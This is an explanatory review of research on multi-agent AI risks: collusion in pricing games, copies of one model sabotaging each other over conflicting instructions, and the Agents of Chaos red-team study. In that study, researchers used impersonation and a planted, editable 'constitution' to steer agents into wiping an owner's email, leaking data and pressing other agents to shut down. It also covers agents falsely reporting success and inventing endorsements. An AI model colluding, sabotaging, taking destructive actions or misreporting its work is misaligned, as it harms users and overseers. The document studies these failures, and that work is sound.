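Testers can try an agent with many prompts and in several harnesses and still know little about how it will behave among other agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They consider agents working within a single organisation. For example, a company might have one agent process new employees, another set up their accounts and a third arrange their pay, each relying on what the others report.

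### Why safe agents need not form a safe group

Agents in a group read text written by other agents, so small errors can build up. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles and answer ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. Its accuracy fell from about 96 per cent at the start to less than 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If the decline was steady, each rewrite lost only about 6 per cent of the answers that were still correct, so the result of testing a single rewrite would probably have looked acceptable.

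Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a company has three agents check every document, and each overlooks a certain kind of error 10 per cent of the time. If their lapses are independent, all three overlook the error in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of cases. If the agents are copies that fail on the same documents, all three overlook it in 10 per cent of cases, and the second and third checks add nothing. Real groups fall somewhere in between. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model to monitor a group of agents, ideally one from a different family.

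Shared resources create incentives that a lone agent does not have, or make harmless habits harmful. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One assistant doing this is a minor nuisance, and a tester might rate it as helpful. If everybody has one, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty because so many reservations go unused.

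Agents can also combine abilities that are harmless separately. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers divided requests for insecure code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Neither model alone succeeded more than 3 per cent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

That experiment relied on a person with bad intentions to divide up the work, but a group can behave worse than its members without such a person. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team, where agents with different roles worked towards a common goal. The groups found solutions that were more effective but less ethical than those of a single agent. These two simulations are enough to refute the assumption that a model which behaves well alone will also behave well in a group,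 though they can't establish that every group has this problem.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but their actions clash. For example, two careful drivers who both want to avoid a crash will still collide if one keeps to the left and the other to the right.

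Conflict occurs when agents have different but not completely opposed goals and end up with one result when another would have helped at least one agent without hurting any of the others. Completely opposed goals are excluded because one agent can then gain only what another loses. This definition is much broader than the everyday meaning of the word, and it includes overfishing as well as war. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time.

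Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually because it harms somebody else. Two firms that agree on a high price are cooperating, but their customers pay more. A developer therefore cannot simply train agents to cooperate as much as possible.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which can lead to any of these failures and often occur together:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't, and may have a reason to hide them, as the seller of a used car does.
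- Network effects: the connections between agents matter as well as the agents themselves. An error can spread from one to the next, or a fault in one underlying model can affect thousands of agents at once.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favour some dispositions over others. In a simulation where later generations could inherit successful strategies, Claude models went on cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while Gemini models often fell below 60 per cent.
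- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to each other can start a feedback loop. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that fast trading algorithms had contributed to the crash but not caused it.
- Commitment and trust: agents may miss a good deal because neither can rely on the other. But an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat.
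- Emergent agency: a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups offer attackers new methods and new targets, such as malicious instructions that one agent passes on to the next.

Emergent agency was the most speculative of the seven, and Hammond and colleagues had no case study for it. The OpenAI agents mentioned earlier were meant to be isolated, but they communicated and acted together during internal pre-release testing in July 2026. Their behaviour is a case of what Anderson classes as collusion.

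### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude models. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work within the shared project, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen almost any name.

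Other groups were just as uniform. Agents in a writers' workshop, given no guidance on subject matter, repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two programming projects. The agents could have compared notes, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

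A duplicate title does no damage, but agents that all behave the same way can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. An agent that constantly checks for a free place is more likely to get one, so this approach is sensible for each agent. A lone agent in the same system would have had no competitors, and its frequent checks would have seemed diligent. But all the agents took this approach, setting up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

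Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing. Its success depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. Being able to talk did not help agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total reward.

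### How matching prices pays the sellers

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

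Economists call the first kind of collusion explicit and the second tacit. An invented example shows how tacit collusion can work. Two sellers each pay 10 for an item. In every round, 100 buyers each want one item and will pay up to 20. They buy from the cheaper seller, or divide evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 16, each sells 50 items at a margin of 6 and earns 300. A seller that cuts its price to 15 attracts all 100 buyers at a margin of 5 and earns 500, so undercutting is more profitable if there is only one round.

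Now suppose the rival sees the lower price and matches it from the next round on. Both then sell 50 items at a margin of 5 and earn 250 per round. The seller that cut its price gained 200 in the first round but loses 50 in every later round, so the gain is gone after four of them. Over ten rounds it earns 500 + 9 × 250, or 2,750, instead of the 3,000 it could have earned by leaving the price at 16. If each seller expects the other to match any cut, neither has a reason to make one.

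At a price of 16, the buyers pay 1,600 per round in total, instead of the 1,100 they would have paid if competition had driven the price down to 11. The extra 500 goes to the sellers, who together earn 600 instead of 100.

The threat of matching weakens as the number of sellers grows. If eight sellers charge 16, each earns only 75 per round on average. A seller that cut its price to 15 would earn 500 once, a gain of 425, and then lose only 12.5 in each later round, so the losses would take 34 rounds to cancel the gain. An explicit agreement is therefore more useful to a large group of sellers, and a private channel is more dangerous for their customers.

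A shared price suggests collusion only if it stays well above the sellers' costs, because fierce competition also leads sellers to charge the same price, close to cost. German petrol stations widely adopted pricing algorithms, which were much simpler programs than language models, from 2017. A study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that margins over the wholesale price then rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all markets that had any competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude.

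Training can strengthen or weaken such habits. In the simulated competition between vending-machine businesses mentioned earlier, Claude often lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8.

### Deciding whom to believe

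Agents in a group have to judge one another's reports. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

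Another experiment tested the opposite problem, in which the group has to believe a single member against an apparent consensus. For example, four agents might be choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ann's favour, and each also knows one point in Ben's favour that the others don't. Ben is ahead by four points to three, but each agent alone sees Ann ahead by three to one. The group can choose correctly only if the agents mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

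For each model, Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 problems of this type, about hiring, investments and buying property. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. Random guessing would have been right half the time, but the facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had all of it.

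Anthropic acknowledges that people in groups make the same mistake. It also points out that making agents generally more suspicious or more trusting would not solve both problems. A more suspicious agent would catch the lying scout more often, but it would also be more likely to dismiss the one colleague who knew about Ben.

### When instructions are incompatible

Anthropic asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own. Anthropic designed the test after seeing related behaviour in real use.

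The company ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out by force, and some when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce or were never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, whereas 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They undid the damage, apologised and asked for a human to intervene.

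The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it counts only how the runs ended. The Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and the figure leaves out that earlier harm. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily better at coordination and can use force sooner.

Some of the truces were also questionable. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to find out which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. The three requests were incompatible, so no truce could have satisfied everybody, but the users might reasonably have expected to make the choice themselves.

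### One agent for each user or one for everybody

Competing requests can cause harm even when nobody resorts to sabotage. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied simulated users whose requests competed for something but left room for compromise. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, served all of them. In others each user had a separate agent, and these either could or could not send messages to one another. The study covers five models and 77 scenarios, and 74 of the scenarios form a benchmark called MAMUBench. There were four environments:

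- Computing budget: agents for 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance that is too small for all their jobs.
- Merge queue: agents for four programmers try to get corrections into a shared program before a deadline, with limited capacity for the necessary checks.
- Clinic: agents for urgent patients seek appointments in a full calendar, so for each one they have to move a routine patient and find that person a new time.
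- Personal assistants: agents for 4, 8 or 16 people arrange a group meal or trip, and one person has a particular request, such as eating early because of medication.

The table gives results for the two Claude models when run as separate agents that could exchange messages. For the computing budget and the merge queue, the score is the value of the completed work as a percentage of the highest possible value. For the clinic, it is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

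| Environment | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the personal assistant environment, the coordinator honoured the particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

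No agent took charge of the computing budget. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed or advised the others, which improved results at every team size. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen still did not.

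GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, which users would probably resent. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who looked only at the total would reward agents for overriding people.

In the merge queue, the separate agents seldom put the most valuable corrections first. The score rose to 97 per cent for both Claude models when a lead and all the agents were told the order of priority and the lead dropped the last correction at the start. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order.

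When the clinic's agents failed, it was often because they did not act on information they had. When patients' details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 agents missed some urgent patients, but in 80 per cent of these cases at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Agents gave many of the missed patients a later date, and Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or advice on self-care. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators in the table. The same instructions might have improved the coordinators too, so the rise does not prove that a team beats a coordinator when both are well instructed.

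The personal assistants' simpler problem was that they placed orders before reading their messages. In at least 94 per cent of completed team runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had it in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases to compare remedies. With no change, 45.5 per cent of the Opus 5 reruns honoured the request, which shows how much depended on chance. Letting only a lead place the order raised this to only 47.4 per cent, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1 per cent.

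A lead thus helped a great deal with the computing budget but hardly at all with a group dinner. The effect of messaging also varied. When Opus 5 agents could send messages, their score with the computing budget rose from 7 to 30 per cent, but their score in the clinic fell from 81.0 to 69.5 per cent. Without messages, the clinic agents could still read shared notes about the patients, which may have been enough. In Anthropic's pricing game, a private channel made collusion easier.

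Anderson sees a similar difficulty in training. Agents trained to follow another agent's directions may work well together but drop their own task too readily when a group pushes them towards another. Agents trained to compete may resist such pressure but exploit or attack others. A developer who corrects one fault has to check whether the other has become worse.

The coordinator is more useful as a point of comparison than as a solution. It could see every user's request, but real users may be strangers or competitors who would not share their plans with one agent. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that there may be nobody who can appoint a lead when a group forms on its own.

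### Where groups do well

Groups can also be useful, sometimes because the agents are free to do things their designer did not specify. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents.

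Most of the group's advantage came from searching beyond the core code, to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods' cost per flaw to be comparable. Both methods found the same 12 flaws, but each also found many that the other missed. The agents in the group had also built their own tools and begun to specialise, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future.

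Groups of agents are well suited to searching for flaws because an agent that misses one does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game, where each part depends on the others. The games were poor with every model. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted hundreds of changes that clashed and never became part of the game. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents running on the newer Sonnet 5 got a high proportion of their changes accepted while also collaborating on shared files.

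With progress like this, a failure in an older model may not persist in newer ones. Newer models were also better at spotting the lying scout and at ending the conflict over programming languages. But the coordinator still outperformed separate Sonnet 5 agents in all four environments of *Worse Together*, so good teamwork on code had not solved the problem of serving different users. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who propose using several agents to serve users.

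### How far laboratory groups resemble real ones

Most of these experiments used copies of a single model, often started together with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. The result of 18 out of 30 therefore doesn't estimate how often real agents would make the same choice. The next section covers *Agents of Chaos* and simulations that mix different companies' models, which come closer to real conditions.

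Real agents may still be more alike than they appear. Few companies can afford to develop a leading model, so agents with different names and owners may run on the same model. Hammond and colleagues warn that such agents could share biases and security weaknesses. Anthropic also expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more similarly than people would.

Using different models does not necessarily make a group safer. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two models controlled simulated cars that had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. Unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When the researchers trained one model on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left, the models failed in 31 of 40. Tests using groups of identical models may therefore overstate the danger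 of shared mistakes and understate the danger of incompatible habits.

The experiments also lacked many of the institutions that restrain people. Anthropic notes that its agents had no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to and no colleagues who would remember them. A real marketplace could exclude an agent that cheated, and a real programmer might notice within minutes that two agents were undoing each other's work. But some of the agents in a real market will belong to people who want to exploit the others.

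The causes these experiments identify are better established than the rates they measure. Agents that share limited capacity will face the same incentives whichever model they use, but their responses vary greatly, as the figures for cancelling other people's jobs show. Measuring those responses for every likely combination would take a great deal of computation. A single pass through MAMUBench's 74 scenarios with separate Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the group of 45 agents used to find 266 security flaws.

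## What happens when agents work among people and other agents

Most of the groups described so far worked in controlled experiments, where researchers chose the agents, gave each one a goal and decided when to stop. An agent in ordinary use may run for weeks, keep notes for itself, read email from strangers and have no particular task.

An agent working among people and other agents has to work out from text who is entitled to what, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email in the same form, as tokens in its context. Its mistakes last longer because it writes them into its notes and later reads them back as facts. Nobody controls who takes part, so the people and agents around it may be careless, hostile or joking. Researchers have observed agents under some or all of these conditions in a university laboratory, on a public website, in simulated towns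 and in an office shop. They have reported some startling behaviour, though it often has a more ordinary explanation.

### Whose instructions count

In *Agents of Chaos*, the most detailed account, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe six agents they ran in February 2026. They used OpenClaw, an open-source harness that Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025 (Lewis, *Autoreflection*, 2026). OpenClaw connects a language model of the owner's choice to a computer, messaging services and a set of text files. One file describes the agent's character, another holds its long-term memory, and a third lists what to check when the software wakes the agent, by default every 30 minutes. The agent can rewrite all of these files, including its own instructions.

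Four agents, called Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and talked to people and other agents by email and on Discord, a chat service. Twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them for two weeks. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, one of which happened shortly after the two weeks. They also describe five more in which an attack failed or the agents behaved better than expected.

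In the first case, Natalie, a researcher who did not own Ash, asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, and Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but Natalie kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and confirmed when Ash double-checked. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine and lost access to its mail. Its owner, who had known nothing about this, wrote "You broke my toy" and had to reinstall the software by hand.

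Ash lacked an ordinary tool, and a persistent person steered it towards the only drastic action available and approved that action twice. Ash also seems to have misunderstood what a local reset would do, because the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. This explanation makes Ash look less like an agent betraying its owner out of loyalty to a stranger, but the owner would still have reason to worry, since Ash never asked him before destroying something of his.

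Other researchers exploited the same weakness more directly. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails after he said he was short of time. Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. Doug and Mira stored their conversations with a non-owner in files that grew over time. The non-owner then sent ten large attachments, which disabled the email server.

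Impersonation worked when the attacker changed channels. A researcher gave himself the owner's display name on Discord, and Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different. In a new private channel, however, Ash could not see the earlier conversation and accepted the name. The impostor then got Ash to delete its memory and configuration files. In a later case, Natalie impersonated the owner and got Ash to send its entire mailing list an invented accusation against a named person.

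In the case that best combines all three problems, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document was on an outside page that the researcher could edit, and he later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash at first refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent unasked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

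Two of the eleven cases did not involve an attack. In one, Quinn's answers about politically sensitive subjects repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error", which Shapira and colleagues attribute to Moonshot, the model's provider. In the other, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, although their machines had different software. Agents can pass on bad practices in the same way, as the constitution shows.

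### Loops and false reports

The study of loops began with a false alarm. Ash and Flux seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. The researchers then tried to create a real loop in four ways:

- They asked Ash to check its files until nothing changed. It stopped sensibly after about three minutes.
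- They asked Ash to monitor a file that each check would alter. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- They had Ash contact Flux to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
- They told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The two did so, and along the way they designed a protocol for coordinating agents.

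Accounts differ widely on how long the last exchange went on. The paper version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens. The version on the project's website, which links to the conversation logs, gives about one hour, after which the agents cancelled the scheduled jobs themselves. Even 60,000 tokens is a small amount, since the 45 agents that searched for security flaws in Anthropic's experiment used 450 times as many. The instructions also practically guaranteed a loop. The two background programs are more serious, because they resulted from a routine request and would have kept running after everyone had forgotten the conversation.

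In both the monitoring case and the email case, Ash reported success too early. It made another false report after publishing a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash removed the names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server. It claimed the record was gone, but the names were still in the current conversation, and another researcher noticed the contradiction. Ash also announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times and then answered the next person who wrote.

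Ash had no way to mute a channel or remove itself from the server, so these statements, which look like lies, were promises it could not keep. It accurately explained the difference between stored memory and the current conversation. False reports from an agent still do more harm than those from a chatbot, because owners and other agents may act on them. For example, someone who was told that a password had been deleted would see no need to change it.

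An agent's promise to behave better can be just as unreliable. After Doug warned Mira that a researcher was probing their file systems, Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so it may not have affected later sessions.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They looked for vulnerabilities, which a single example can prove, and did not estimate failure rates or record every failed attempt. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against sharing an agent among several users or giving untrusted people direct access to its channels. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights. An owner who followed the advice would avoid some of these attacks, though strangers could still email the agent.

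People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their scheduling tools to act on their own. Ash was involved in seven of the eleven cases, so the study cannot show whether Kimi or Claude is safer. The agents resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of a trick that used fake system commands, and Ash refused to forge an email sender's address no matter how Natalie framed the request.

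### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, it registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. Agents there appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism and write manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

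A large number of agents does not imply a large number of independent participants. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents claimed at the time, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

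People also influence posts that they do not write. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an owner's configuration files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it discusses. The site also supplied a file of suggestions, such as starting a discussion about life as an agent or sharing something the agent had "helped your human with". Posts about "my human", which readers found touching or sinister, used wording from this file.

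Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent to check Moltbook every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, but a person may prompt it at any time. Li scored each of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between their posts by the average gap. Gaps of exactly four hours give a score of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours also average four hours but score about 1.2. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of authors who scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent who scored above 1 as influenced by people. The other 29.9 per cent were unclear.

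The threshold of 0.5 probably excludes many agents that were running on their own, because an agent need not post every time it wakes. If an agent wakes at regular intervals and posts with independent probability q each time, its score will be about √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if q is above 0.75. An agent that posts a quarter of the times it wakes scores about 0.87 and counts as unclear. Li acknowledges that hosting problems could also make posts irregular. Conversely, a person could get a low score by writing posts and scheduling them evenly. Lewis presents three agents whose posts have machine signatures that, in Lewis's view, rule out a person controlling them.

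Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login details. Irregular posters made up 87.7 per cent of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and Li concludes that agents run by people returned first. But Li also attributes a high share of regular posters over the following days to autonomous agents resuming before people did. These explanations contradict each other, which weakens the check. The method also leaves out the 82 per cent of authors who had posted fewer than five times.

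The evidence on the famous themes is somewhat better. Li traced six of them to their earliest posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts that posted irregularly. The phrase "my human" came from the site's suggestions, and the origin of the secret-language theme was unclear. The first manifesto against humanity came from an author with a score of 0.88, which would also fit an autonomous agent that posts on about 22 per cent of its wakings. Li counts this theme as human-driven mainly because its share of posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent after the shutdown.

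People therefore probably prompted or wrote much of what made headlines, but nobody has established how much. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity, states that its authors could not determine whether any given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

Most of the agents' posts were less exciting. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days. A classifier rated two-thirds of the posts as neutral in tone, and anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts. Most comments replied directly to a post, and few led to a longer exchange. Some agents also published passwords and access keys, which was a more immediate problem for their owners than hostility to humanity.

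The agents did not form much of a society either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that they interacted a great deal but hardly adapted to one another, and that no agent kept a position of influence. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) found that over nearly five months, individual agents' output became less varied and slightly more like that of other agents. Some agents remained unusual. In interviews and a survey, their owners described giving them distinctive material and changing it when the output became repetitive, so people seem to have contributed to the agents' originality.

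### Errors that become memories

The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, lets the public watch agents from several companies work together. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is an outside observer's account of the project. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, and they communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. They usually spend one to three weeks on a goal, such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty.

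An agent starts each session with its goal, recent messages and a memory file. After 40 actions it decides what to add to the file, and when the file grows too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. The agent tends to preserve conclusions better than the doubts attached to them. A doubt kept in one summary can still be lost in the next, much as facts disappeared when GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles.

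During the poverty project, the agents built a website that checked whether people were eligible for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and made a note to mention it in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

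This misled the recipients, whatever the cause. A person who wrote it would almost certainly be lying, but an agent may have been repeating and slightly improving a claim recorded in its memory as fact. Kozobarich's account fits this explanation, although it does not show how much was due to faulty memory and how much to the pressure to win support.

In another episode, the agents invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them that it did not exist, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting. In a later history of the Village, one agent called this a "formative moment", when the agents had trusted their shared experience over official statements. The correction was only a few lines of text, while the agents had a day's worth of records of their search. They took those records as evidence that the document existed, although the records showed only that they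 had searched for it.

Agents can also talk one another out of a true belief. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent presented the message with its time stamp. Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat, and they began to doubt the record. The agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

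Kozobarich describes the Village as a field site rather than a controlled experiment. The agents' models, instructions and goals have changed over time, and observers tend to report the most interesting episodes. The Village can therefore illustrate how errors spread, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### A shop and a marketplace

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 real money and goods to run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose products, set prices and talked to customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. It turned down $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and sold metal cubes at a loss. Around 1 April, it claimed for a while to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie.

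The losses are fairly easy to explain. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed testing the agent, and Anthropic suspected that training it to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. The claim to be human is harder to explain, and Anthropic did not know what had caused it. After weeks of writing a shopkeeper's messages, the model may simply have continued with what a human shopkeeper would write. This kind of drift away from the assistant's character, described earlier, would explain the claim without assuming that the agent had an identity crisis.

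Project Deal was a marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In versions where some people had a stronger model than others, the stronger model got better deals, but the people with the weaker one did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The agents need not have hidden anything for this to happen, because a seller who receives a reasonable price cannot know what another agent would have obtained. The employees were also colleagues trading inexpensive things, so the result may not hold for strangers negotiating over a house.

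### When the neighbours break the rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built simulated towns to see how agents behave over weeks. Each town had ten agents with roles such as engineer, explorer and conflict mediator. The agents could visit more than 40 places, use over 120 tools and pass laws with 70 per cent of the vote. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and agents had to earn energy to survive. The researchers ran five towns for up to 15 days from the same starting conditions, changing only the models.

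The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, and the numbers of survivors from *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026).

| Model running the town | Recorded crimes | Surviving agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of models | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |

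The towns lasted for different lengths of time, so their crime totals alone are misleading. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day. The GPT-5-mini town was peaceful, but its agents neglected the actions they needed to stay alive. In the Claude town, agents cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour of proposals, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Emergence AI suspects they approved almost everything without real debate.

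In the mixed town, Claude-based agents committed theft and intimidation, although they had committed no crimes when they lived only with each other. Emergence AI concludes that safety depends on the whole population and suggests that a safe agent can learn bad norms from its neighbours.

Scarcity or retaliation could explain the same behaviour. An agent that others rob or threaten may steal to survive or use threats in self-defence without having adopted their norms. This situation never arose in the Claude town, where no one robbed or threatened anyone. The design also made crime easy. Agents had tools for punching, intimidation and arson, and *Guardrails Between Agents* notes that reporting a crime had no effect and no crime was punished. To distinguish learning from need, researchers could give the Claude agents plenty of energy and protection while letting them watch others steal.

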